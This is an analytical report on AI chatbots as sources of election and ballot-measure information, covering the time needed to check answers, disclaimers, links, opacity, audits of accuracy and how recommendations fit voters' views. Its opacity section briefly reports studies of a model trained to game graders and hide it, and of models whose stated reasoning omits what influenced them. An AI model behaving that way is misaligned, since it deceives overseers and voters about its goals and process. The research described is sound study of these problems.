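Speed asymmetry is the gap between the seconds an AI system needs to answer and the time a person needs to check the answer. Suppose a chatbot summarises ten ballot measures in a minute and makes six factual claims about each, such as what the current law is, who would pay and when the change would take effect. Checking all 60 claims at two minutes each would take two hours. A voter who did this would save no time over reading about ten measures in California's official guide, which takes about an hour and a half at four to five pages per measure and two minutes a page.

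Two minutes is a realistic estimate of how long people spend on a question when they open a source the AI has linked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that people who did this spent 2.11 minutes on a yes-or-no question, compared with 1.08 minutes when they had links but opened none.

Most voters will check only a few claims. If one claim in ten is wrong, independently of the others, a voter who checks five at random has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of finding an error. The other 59% of the time, she finds none and may decide that the answer is reliable, though it contains six errors on average. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one error, she would have to check 22 claims, which would take 44 minutes.

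She can do better by checking the claims that decide her votes. If each vote depends on one claim, checking all ten takes 20 minutes. Without those checks, the chance that at least one of her ten votes rests on an error is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Checking these claims still can't reveal a fact that the chatbot left out.

Auditors have the same problem on a larger scale. Checking 400 claims at two minutes each takes more than 13 hours. If 10% are wrong, the system's true error rate is probably between 7% and 13%. If the company replaces the model the next day, the auditor has to start again. Even an unchanged system varies from one search to the next. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) cites a 33% inconsistency rate in whether Google shows an AI summary for the same query. Spreading an audit over several days makes it more representative, but the system is also more likely to change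 during the test. This happened to States United when Google began answering many of its election questions with only links.

An election office that moves a polling place can correct its own website within minutes, but a chatbot may keep giving the old address from its training data or an outdated copy of the page. A newspaper that prints a wrong address can publish a correction for the same readers, but the election office can't see the conversations in which a chatbot gave the old address, so it doesn't know whom to warn.

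### Disclaimers

A disclaimer is the easiest way to encourage checking, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Kıyak and colleagues showed half of their medical students the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". The students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. They already relied on the advice so little that a warning could hardly have reduced their reliance much.

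*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports an experiment with 400 people on whether disclaimers help people judge AI advice. Participants answered difficult questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many beans were in a jar. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was randomly good or bad, and could revise their answers. Some participants also saw a reminder to verify the advice. On the law school questions, when bad advice contradicted their first answer, participants kept that answer 56% of the time with the reminder and 44% without it. Those who saw the reminder also followed good advice slightly more often. On the jar estimates, the reminder did not make people significantly better at telling good advice from bad.

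The reminder took little time, but people rated the advice as less helpful. That gives companies a reason to leave disclaimers out. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn says that dropping medical disclaimers makes people worry less about false advice and use the product more. People may also stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer, and voters can't use a general warning to work out which of 60 claims to doubt.

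More specific warnings have larger effects, but also larger drawbacks. In the same experiment, some participants saw the words GPT-4o was least certain about highlighted in red. On the law school questions, they rejected bad advice 62% of the time, but they followed good advice only 52% of the time, compared with 66% without highlighting. The difference in following good advice could be due to chance. They also took longer and rated the advice as less accurate. Steyvers and colleagues found that plain wording such as "I am not sure" lowers readers' confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people could better tell which answers were likely to be wrong, although their own answers did not become more accurate.

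### Source links

Kim and colleagues tested links and explanations separately. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions with prewritten answers from a fictional AI system. Half of the answers were wrong. All the links were real, and most led to relevant and accurate pages.

| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
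| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often agreed with the wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while links reduced agreement with wrong ones. When an answer included an explanation, as most chatbot answers do, adding links reduced agreement with wrong answers by only about six percentage points.

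The small effect is unsurprising, since 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Some of that gap may reflect other differences between people who choose to check and those who don't.

Links can also reassure people who never open them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues found in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025) that citations, even random ones, raised trust in a chatbot's answers. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), participants spent more time on an answer with references, but there was no evidence that they noticed invalid ones.

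The effort of checking is probably a large part of why people accept answers unchecked. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A link to the sentence that sets the tax rate meets that condition, but a link to a whole voter guide does not. Showing the evidence inside the answer, for example behind a dropdown button, can also get more people to look at it, according to research cited in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026).

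### Making people answer first

Designers can also require users to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in single decisions, they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But three of them failed to reduce bias among 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among those who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the people who most need help.

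According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier work found that the designs that most reduced over-reliance often struck people as frustrating or cumbersome. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, one version of the advice left out the final answer, so people had to work it out themselves. They rejected more bad advice, but some also ignored good advice, and when estimating the contents of jars they spent nearly twice as long on this version relative to their first estimate. People who find a voting tool this annoying may switch to a chatbot that answers at once.

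A voter who chooses a side on an unfamiliar measure before asking an AI system would be doing little more than guessing. It makes more sense for her to read the official summary first and write down what matters to her. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) studied 77 people who worked with a chatbot into which researchers had inserted false information. Those who relied on it too much tended to skip reading the task carefully at the start and to copy whole paragraphs from its answers. Reading a summary takes a few minutes and doesn't require any company to redesign its product.

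### The case for fast answers

Even careless use of an AI system can improve decisions if the system is right often enough. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, ChatGPT was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, against 45.8% for people working alone. If people used it the same way regardless of its accuracy, access would have raised their scores whenever it was right more than 36% of the time. At 90% accuracy, they would have solved about 67% of the puzzles.

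AI can help more when time is short. With 30 seconds per puzzle, people solved 32.6% without AI, while frequent users solved 71.3% when it gave them the right answer and 12.1% when it gave them the wrong one. A voter with ten measures left on the evening before a postal deadline faces similar time pressure. But these puzzles were designed to mislead people who think alone, so the gain on an ordinary measure is probably smaller.

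Fast answers could also leave more time for deliberation. Rikki Powers, the Baltimore voter who cut his research from about 20 hours to one, could have spent some of the time he saved deciding what he wanted from a candidate. But the experiments suggest that people tend to stop asking questions once they have a satisfying answer. When Kim and colleagues added an explanation to a correct answer without links, the share of people likely to ask a follow-up question fell from 71.4% to 28.2%. Their participants were paid to finish a set of questions, though, and voters who care about a measure may well keep asking.

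The case for speed is strongest for people who would otherwise do almost no research, because they give up little deliberation by asking a chatbot. Atkinson and Saproza argue that chatbots are more likely than voting advice applications to reach voters who lack political information. But these voters are less likely than Powers to notice a wrong answer, so how much they benefit depends heavily on the system's accuracy.

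## Opacity: what cannot be seen behind an answer

A voter who checks every claim in an AI system's answer still can't see why it made those claims and left out others. Suppose she asked whether the Swiss population initiative would lower rents, and the answer gave one sentence to housing and four to the loss of the EU treaties. All five sentences could be true. The emphasis might reflect the evidence, the text the model learned from, an instruction from the company or the pages a search returned. Only some of these would be good reasons to trust the emphasis, but the answer looks the same in every case.

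### Four things an answer can hide

Training gives a model tendencies that nobody wrote down. The model learns first from text and then from ratings of its answers, and either stage could make it more sceptical of, for instance, limits on immigration. The operator, the company or group that runs the chatbot, can also add standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. These may tell it to present both sides, but a campaign could also build a "neutral" ballot helper on a commercial model and instruct it to dwell on costs.

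If the system searches the web, software decides which pages the model reads. The model then turns what it has read into a conclusion through billions of calculations, and the reasons it gives in its answer may not describe that process.

| What is hidden | What the voter sees | What an outside auditor can find out | What a regulator could demand, if the law allows | What the company knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
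| Tendencies from training | One answer | Patterns across many answers | Training records and access to the model | The data and methods, but not every tendency they produced |
| The operator's instructions | Nothing, unless the operator publishes them | Hints from the system's behaviour | The full text | The full text, if it is the operator |
| Choice of sources | The links shown | Which links recur across many searches | Selection rules and search logs | The rules and logs |
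| The path from reasons to conclusion | The stated reasons | Whether changing a detail changes the answer | Test results and access for experts | Only part of it |

Instructions are the easiest of these to reveal. Anthropic publishes the instructions it gives Claude in its own apps. Elon Musk's xAI began publishing those for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after an unauthorised change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Instructions can also affect how AI models handle subjects that come up in ballot measures. Swissinfo's *How Google's AI-generated overviews shape Swiss democracy* describes a study by the universities of Oxford and Potsdam in which AI models edited people's opinion posts. Grok's edits leaned against abortion, and the researchers found evidence that an instruction from its developers contributed to the bias.

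Tendencies a model picks up in training are much harder to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the automated graders used in training, and to hide this. Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong with it. Three had the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and all three succeeded. The fourth could only question the model, as most outside auditors do, and failed.

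Source links partly show voters which sources an AI system selected, but few people open them. Pew Research Center (2025) found that Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. Even a voter who opened every link would not see which pages were missing, such as a newspaper's analysis. The New Jersey Institute of Technology's *Data Scientists Say It's Not You, It's Google* reports that researchers there examined more than 14,000 search results and found that Google's summaries withhold information from better sources that restrict its AI training bots.

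### What Google and Bing cited on the population initiative

The most detailed evidence on how AI summaries select sources for a ballot measure comes from the Swiss vote of 14 June 2026. AlgorithmWatch CH, an organisation that monitors the effects of algorithms, and the University of Zurich collected summaries from Google and Bing for almost nine weeks before the vote. Hertweck's *Restricted (Over)view* describes how the team combined 57 search terms with eight endings, such as "arguments", "how to vote?", "yes", "no" or nothing, to produce 456 queries in German, French, Italian, Romansh and English. The terms included "sustainability initiative", the supporters' name for the proposal, and "chaos initiative", the opponents' name. Software entered the queries twice a day from Zurich and Bern.

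The 192,976 searches produced 47,728 summaries with more than 940,000 citations, or about 20 per summary. Those citations led to fewer than 14,000 different web addresses, and 78 addresses supplied more than half of them. Some concentration was inevitable because the software repeated closely related queries for weeks, and an official page on the initiative deserves frequent citation. But a mistake on one of the 78 pages could have reached many voters, whichever of the 456 queries they typed.

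Seven people read and labelled the 638 most-cited pages, which covered about 82% of all citations. They recorded who published each page, which initiative it was about and its position, on a scale from "pro" through "overview" to "con". At least two people independently labelled 178 of the pages. They agreed on the topic of 87% of these pages, and on the exact position of 83% of that subset. The lead investigator resolved the conflicting labels on 47 pages. The labels are good enough to show a broad pattern, but a small difference between the two camps could come from the labelling itself.

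For the results it gave to the press, the team dropped the queries that used "termination initiative", another of the opponents' names for the proposal, so that the two sides' wordings were roughly equal in number. It counted only labelled pages about this initiative. Swissinfo reports that Google showed a summary for 43% of the queries in this analysis. It also reports that about a third of the cited sources were balanced, and that more were critical of the initiative than supported it.

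AlgorithmWatch CH stresses that this last finding does not show which way the answers lean, because the team labelled the cited pages and not the summaries. A summary can draw on six critical articles and two supportive ones and still give each side a paragraph, or draw on balanced pages and give one side far more space. Hertweck told Swissinfo that her initial impression was that summaries usually listed arguments for both sides but sometimes explained one side at length and only mentioned the other. Nobody had yet measured the balance of the answers, and the project's results page, Hertweck's *RAISD* (2026), lists no later analysis.

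The tilt in the sources is also roughly what one would expect from the Swiss press. The *Abstimmungsmonitor Juni 2026* (2026), by fög, a media research centre at the University of Zurich, rated the tone of 1,200 articles about the initiative from −100 (entirely negative) to +100. The average was −23, mainly because so many parties, officials and associations opposed the initiative. A search engine that picked Swiss articles at random would have cited more critical than supportive ones. Whether it should correct for that is a question about neutrality, which can't be settled by counting citations.

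Feinheit, a Zurich advertising agency, compared the answers themselves and found that ChatGPT and Gemini highlighted more arguments against the initiative, while Google's AI summaries were "on the side of the initiative's supporters". If that is right, Google's summaries leaned the opposite way from their sources. Swissinfo's brief account gives neither the number of questions nor the rule for scoring the answers, so the comparison is much weaker evidence than the citation data, but it is a reason to measure the balance of the summaries properly.

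### Obstacles to outside research

In the opening days of the Swiss data, around 80% of queries to Bing returned an AI summary. Within days the share fell to the low single digits, and at one point it was almost zero. Some searches returned irrelevant pages, even in Chinese or Arabic script. Hertweck thinks Microsoft may have detected the team's software and fed it irrelevant results, but the team could not confirm this, and making the software less conspicuous did not help. Google repeatedly changed the layout of its results pages, which made the software miss citations. The team recovered them because it had saved every page in full.

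These problems limit the comparison between the two engines. Most of the Bing data come from the first week, while the Google data cover the whole campaign. Even so, the engines cited different sources at different rates, and the sources also differed by language. Hertweck attributes these differences to choices by the companies. The differences certainly show that other summaries were possible, but two engines with different collections of web pages could cite different sources even if nobody at either company had made a decision about the initiative.

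Differences by language matter in Switzerland, where citizens vote on the same text in four languages. This concern predates AI summaries. *Popular Votes and Algorithms in Switzerland* used Google data on the June 2023 climate law vote to illustrate how location, language and the wording of a query can give citizens unequal information. Searches from two cities can show only part of what voters across the country saw.

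The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers some access to platforms' data, but this helps less than one might hope. AlgorithmWatch, the Swiss group's Berlin counterpart, made one of the first requests under the new rules for data on Google's summaries. It used an interface that Google provides for researchers to study three German state elections, which were contests between parties and candidates. *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen* (Reuter, 2026) reports that AlgorithmWatch ran almost 4,500 queries in July 2026. Questions about opinion polls never produced a summary, while questions about parties and candidates produced one 40% to 50% of the time. Summaries were also rarer for Saxony-Anhalt than for Berlin or Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania.

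The researchers could see these patterns but not the rules behind them. When AlgorithmWatch presented its findings, Google replied that its AI search features are designed to be neutral and objective and do not appear for every search. That reply does not explain why Saxony-Anhalt got fewer summaries.

### Do the stated reasons reveal the process?

A voter could ask the system why it reached its conclusion. Whether that helps depends on what researchers call faithfulness, which means that the explanation describes what actually produced the answer. An unfaithful explanation can still be convincing, as when a manager hires someone out of friendship and then cites the friend's qualifications as the reason.

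In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a hint made them switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Similarly, if a voter mentions that she belongs to a union and this changes the advice she gets, the explanation may discuss only the merits of the measure.

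Planted hints are an artificial test, though. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. The researchers asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. Some models answered yes to both and justified each answer. GPT-4o mini showed such patterns in 13% of pairs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned at length first, did so in only 0.04%. The low rate is reassuring about careless contradictions, but the test would miss a steady political slant, because a model that always favoured one side would answer both versions consistently.

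Models can sometimes describe their own decisions accurately. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose between options such as flats or loans by giving each feature a particular weight, without ever telling the models what the weights were. The models could then report those weights fairly well, and further training made the reports more accurate. A similar ability would be valuable in voting advice, where the voter needs to know how heavily the system weighed rents against treaties. But the researchers could check the reports only because they had set the weights themselves, and nobody knows the true weights behind a commercial chatbot's view of a ballot measure.

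All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may give better or worse explanations. A 2026 University of Zurich study compared models' justifications on political questions with people's. Most of the models' answers seemed coherent but did not follow human patterns of reasoning, according to Netzwoche's *Sprachmodelle klingen schlüssig* (2026). Because the study compared the models with people and not with their own inner workings, it did not test whether their explanations were faithful. But it suggests that voters should be careful about inferring the rest of a chatbot's outlook from the reasons it gives, as they would with a person.

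Chatbots are a particularly poor source of information about the companies that run them. After Google switched to links-only answers for many election questions, States United asked Google's AI why. It attributed the change to efforts to reduce false statements and to make AI search easier to earn money from. Both explanations are plausible, but Google's AI may have had no information about how the company made the decision.

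An unfaithful explanation matters more when the voter defers to the model's recommendation. Whether an argument that the initiative could end free movement with the EU is sound does not depend on what led the model to produce it. But if she defers to the recommendation, she is relying on the process behind it, and an unfaithful explanation misleads her about that process.

### Human advisors are opaque too

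People also give reasons that did not drive their choices. During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, Hall, Johansson and colleagues asked voters about political issues and secretly switched some of their answers to the opposite side. Participants noticed at most 22% of the changes, and many went on to defend opinions they had never expressed (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). A neighbour's explanation of her vote may be no more faithful than a chatbot's explanation of its advice. It would be unfair to reject AI advice because nobody can see how the advisor reached it.

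The usual reply is that voters can judge human advisors in other ways, beginning with their interests. In the press coverage of the population initiative, 23% of the statements fög counted came from the SVP, which sponsored it, and 9% from the government, which opposed it. Readers could see who was speaking and discount the claims accordingly. An AI summary that merges the two sides' statements removes that information unless it names the speakers. Human interests are not always so visible, since campaign groups can choose misleading names and a friend may repeat an advertisement without knowing who paid for it. The reply is therefore strongest for well-known parties and associations.

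Human advisors also disagree. On fög's scale, coverage ranged from −95 in the left-wing *WOZ* to +80 in the right-wing *Weltwoche*, so a reader of both would have met strong arguments on each side. AI systems differ too, as the Google and Bing citations show. But voters have to consult several systems to benefit from these differences, and Google has more than 80% of the Swiss search market.

The clearest advantage of human advisors is that they can be questioned in public. A journalist can confront a party president on television with a contradictory statement from last year, and everyone watching hears the reply. A chatbot answers each voter privately and may answer the next one differently, so catching it in a contradiction does little for other voters. Journalists can question the company instead, but they may learn little, as Google's reply to AlgorithmWatch shows.

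Yet an auditor can ask an AI system the same question a thousand times, varying only the party the voter says she supports, and see whether the recommendation changes. No human advisor would tolerate such a test. It can expose a slant even when the system's instructions are secret and its stated reasons don't reflect how it reached its answer, but only if companies allow auditors to run it. Switzerland's draft law on platforms and search engines does not explicitly cover AI summaries.

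## Factual accuracy: audits of answers about elections

The main audits of 2026 mostly tested answers about how to vote, who is running and whether past elections were honest. This is partly because auditors can look up a voting deadline but not the effects of a ballot measure.

### How an audit works

Auditors first write the questions. Typical questions show the answers most voters would get, while difficult ones reveal more about where a system fails but overstate how often it does. For each question, the auditors write a reference answer from official sources, including the deadlines and exceptions a voter would need. They then ask each system the questions, usually each in a new conversation so that earlier questions can't influence the answer, and compare its answers with the reference answers.

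An audit's results depend on its scoring rule as much as on its questions. Suppose a voter asks whether her neighbour may hand in her ballot, and a chatbot answers that someone else may do so. If state law allows only relatives and carers to do this, one auditor might score the answer as incomplete and another might score it as wrong. Careful auditors have a second person score a sample of the answers to see how often the two scorers disagree.

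Auditors also have to choose how to reach the system. The consumer app shows what voters see, but entering thousands of questions by hand is slow. A developer interface lets software send the questions automatically, but it may lack the instructions and safeguards that the company adds to its app. An audit commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) had collected 151,872 answers from seven AI products by late October, according to Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the testing used a developer interface. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers from both routes and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).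 Every audit that uses a developer interface should include such a comparison and preferably publish it.

### Six models in ten American states

The most detailed audit of voting information comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that works against extremism and authoritarianism. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested the default free models of six companies in June 2026, with web search switched on. For each of ten states, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary voter questions, such as "Can I vote by mail in Ohio?", and five leading questions, such as "Can a voting machine flip my vote in Pennsylvania?" They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, which produced 2,400 responses. An AI model flagged possible mistakes in the answers to ordinary questions, and seven analysts then scored them against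 reference answers.

In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong in some other way. The team concludes that 12% could have misled voters and affected their ability to vote. That figure is probably too low by the team's own definitions, because it classed an answer as incomplete if following it could lead a voter to miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.

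OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its English answers accurate and complete, followed by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61% and 66%. Each model answered only 150 ordinary questions in English, so a score near 64% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The differences among the lower four could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between them and the top two is too large for that.

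GPT-5.5 was also the most expensive model to run, at about 17.5 cents per answer, ten times as much as DeepSeek. De la Fuente and colleagues infer that voters who don't pay for a subscription are more likely to get poor guidance. Their data can't show this because they compared free models from different companies, not free models with paid ones.

Many of the errors involved rules that had changed recently. In Arizona, voters whose ballot signature didn't match the one on file had five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix the problem. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days, and a voter who relied on it could have been up to two days late. In Pennsylvania, a court ruled in 2025 that officials can't reject a mail ballot only because the date on the envelope is missing or wrong. All six models gave the old rule in at least one language. A voter who compared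 answers from two chatbots could easily have found the same error in both.

The models handled false claims much better. They refuted the claims in 91% of their answers to leading questions in English and 89% in Spanish, and affirmed them in 1% and 2%. An AI model scored these answers, and the analysts checked 5% of its scores. Some apparent failures may have been reasonable answers. Five of the six models failed to refute the claim in a question about "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina. But one of the team's questions on that subject refers to illegal harvesting that did happen in the state's 9th congressional district in 2018.

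The team chose the states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the error rates are probably higher than a national average would be. It asked each question only once, although the same model can answer differently the next time. It used a developer interface for every model except Meta's, which it had to question by hand. Each question was a single message without follow-ups, so the test could not detect whether a chatbot might eventually agree with a voter who keeps pressing a false claim.

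### The gap between English and Spanish

In Spanish, only 55% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, 16 percentage points fewer than in English. Another 18% were outdated or wrong, compared with 12% in English. About 64% of the gap in accurate and complete answers came from answers that got the main point right but left out something the voter needed, such as a deadline or the option of casting a provisional ballot without the required identification. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones, so the omissions were not due to a lack of space.

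The gap also varied by model and state. It was seven points for GPT-5.5 but more than 20 for Gemini, DeepSeek and Muse Spark. In Minnesota, accuracy fell from 77% in English to 50% in Spanish. Literal translation caused some of the errors, such as confusing polling places with county election offices. Answers that cited no sources, probably because the model had not searched the web, were especially poor. Overall, about a third of them were complete, but in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. Gardner also reports significant gaps between English and Spanish in the IFPG audit.

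### Why the headline failure rates differ so much

One set of answers can produce several failure rates, all of them accurate. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, a Washington Post investigation, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots make more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses in every American county. Of these guides, 48% named no congressional district, and 22% of the rest named the wrong one. So about 11% of all the guides named a wrong district, and about 59% failed to name the right one. Schaul and Duncan note that ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often only because they usually named no district.

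The definition of failure varies even more between audits.

| Audit | Subject | What counted as a failure | Failure rate | Answers with outdated or false facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United, early 2026 | Voting logistics and candidates | A verifiably false claim | 0% | 0% |
| IFPG, October, in Bot Mutiny | Voting logistics | An outdated or inaccurate answer | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June, English | Voting logistics | An incomplete, outdated or false answer | 29% | 12% |
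| Brennan Center, August, in Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* | Election conspiracy theories | A false claim or a bad citation | About 50% | About 33% |
| Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, May, election questions | Election news and politics | A false claim, a partisan lean or a citation of foreign state media | 90% | About 36% |

Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, reports the highest failure rate. It asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok 3,136 questions about the news and used AI judges to score their answers. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error. If 90% failed in total, about 54% failed only because of a perceived slant or the choice of sources, so the headline figure does not mean that nine in ten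 answers were false.

The AI judges also add uncertainty. Forum AI adjusted them until they agreed with its panel of experts 86% of the time. That is enough agreement to distinguish ChatGPT, which made factual errors in 9% of its answers across all subjects, from Claude (41%) and Grok (43%), but not enough to rank Claude and Grok against each other.

Researchers at the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and kept questioning chatbots' answers. According to Lawrence Norden, a co-author who spoke to Hendrix, every chatbot disputed every theory, even under repeated questioning. But a third of the answers contained a factual error, and half contained either a factual error or a bad citation. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down. The study did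 not cover practical questions about voting.

Longer answers fail more often when a single error makes the whole answer count as wrong. If each claim is right 98% of the time, an answer with five claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, while an answer with 20 claims has about a 33% chance. An answer about alleged fraud in 2020 usually needs many more claims than one about a registration deadline. A model could therefore have very different failure rates on the two subjects even if its individual claims were equally reliable on both.

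States United found factual errors in 6.9% of Google's AI answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025, and none in 402 responses early in 2026. The two rounds are not directly comparable, because the second used a broader set of questions and covered only three of the original six states. At least 79 of the 402 responses also came from Google's links-only format, which contains no written answer that could be wrong. States United scored omissions separately from factual errors. ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates for governor 88.9% of the time and mentioned a state election website in only 39.4% of its responses.

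OpenAI's chatbot does best in several of these tests, with surprisingly similar figures. GPT-5.5 fell short in 11% of its English answers in de la Fuente and colleagues' audit, and ChatGPT made errors in 9% of its answers in Forum AI's. IFPG found wrong or outdated information in about one in ten of ChatGPT's answers on voting, compared with one in three for Claude and one in four for Copilot. The choice of chatbot can therefore matter a great deal, although a new model or a change in web search can quickly alter the ranking.

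### What has improved since 2024

In January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects (2024) brought together election officials, journalists and AI experts to test five models on questions voters might ask. The experts judged more than half of 130 responses to be inaccurate and 40% to be harmful, according to Mufarech (2024) and PBS. One inaccurate response, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message. OpenAI had promised to direct people to the official information site CanIVote.org, but Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that none of the GPT-4 responses mentioned it.

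By June 2026, only 12% of English answers in de la Fuente and colleagues' audit were outdated or false, and 95% of GPT-5.5's citations for ordinary questions led to government sources. The two tests used different questions and scoring rules, so they don't show the exact improvement. Still, the difference is large, even though the 2026 team chose difficult states.

Some of the remaining errors are obvious. Schaul and Duncan report that in October 2026, ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to use voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works. ChatGPT also put a Georgia county in the wrong congressional district because it relied on a small website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", has since corrected the page.

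### Errors about what a measure would do

No published audit appears to have tested whether general-purpose chatbots correctly explain what ballot measures would do, including the state measures on the November 2026 ballot. Neither de la Fuente and colleagues' 200 English questions nor States United's questions include any about ballot measures. IFPG covered races for the House, the Senate and governor, and the Washington Post asked for races and candidates. Researchers have also tested whether AI systems recommend candidates who match a voter's views, but a recommendation can match the voter's views and still be based on a false description of the law.

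Some projects come close to auditing accuracy. The BallotBot experiment by Ash and colleagues tested what voters learned, but not whether each of the chatbot's answers was right. UChicago News' *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes CivicChats, a chatbot for discussing state ballot measures. Its developers are now comparing its effects on voters with those of non-chatbot tools. Balaji and Ashkinaze of the University of Michigan report in *Understanding 2026 ballot measures for scalable AI voter education tooling* that voters do worse than chance on basic two-choice questions about measures. A chatbot could therefore make many mistakes and still be more accurate about a measure than the person asking.

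In one of Forum AI's examples, Gemini stated that health insurance premiums under the Affordable Care Act were rising by 65% to 67% in Arkansas in 2026, when the approved average increase was about 22%. An error of that size could seriously mislead a voter deciding on a measure to subsidise premiums, even if the chatbot had described the measure itself perfectly.

Auditing answers about ballot measures would be difficult but possible. Auditors could check a chatbot's account of the proposed text and current law much as they check a deadline. Under the Californian amendment on supermajority initiatives, for example, an initiative proposing a two-thirds threshold for new taxes would itself need two thirds of the vote, and auditors could test whether the chatbot says so. They could also check whether it reports official cost estimates correctly. They could not score a disputed forecast as true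 or false, but they could check whether the chatbot presents it as disputed and names who made it.

It is hard to predict how well chatbots would explain state ballot measures. Unlike polling places, a state measure is the same for every voter in the state, and its text is fixed once the ballots are printed. The official guide also puts the text and an analysis in one document. But explaining a measure requires knowing the current law, and outdated law was a common cause of error in the June audit.

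One result from Utah is a particular reason for caution. Voters there must write four digits of an identification number on their mail ballots, but officials can verify a ballot without them by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those 9 explained the signature check. Voters who ask what a measure would do ask a similarly broad question, because they usually don't know which clause to ask about.

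## Fit: whether recommendations match the voter's own views

Fit is how well a recommended vote matches the voter's own stated views and priorities. A chatbot can describe every clause of a measure correctly and still recommend the wrong vote for the person asking. Researchers have mostly measured fit for parties, which is easier because they can compare a party's published positions directly with a voter's.

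### The matching formula

A common way to measure fit is to place the voter and each party on a scale for every issue and add up the distances between them. Atkinson and Saproza, whose study of German voters appears below, use a version that also counts how much the voter cares about each issue:

party's score = −Σ (importance of the issue × distance between voter and party)

A party that agrees with the voter on everything scores zero, and disagreement pushes the score below zero. In this example, the voter cares most about climate policy:

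| Issue | Voter's position | Importance | Party A | Party B | A's weighted distance | B's weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 8 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Climate | 4 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 × 4 = 20 | 5 × 0 = 0 |
| Immigration | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Score | | | | | −25 | −16 |

Without the weights, A is closer to the voter, with a total distance of 6 against 7 for B. With the weights, B ranks higher, scoring −16 against −25 for A, because A is four points away from the voter on the issue that matters most to her.

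The result is sensitive to that one weight. If climate had an importance of 3, B would still win, −16 to −17. At 2, A would win, −13 to −16. A questionnaire can collect the number, but when a voter tells a chatbot that she "cares quite a bit about climate", the chatbot has to interpret the phrase, and its interpretation could decide which party it names.

### Tests with party profiles
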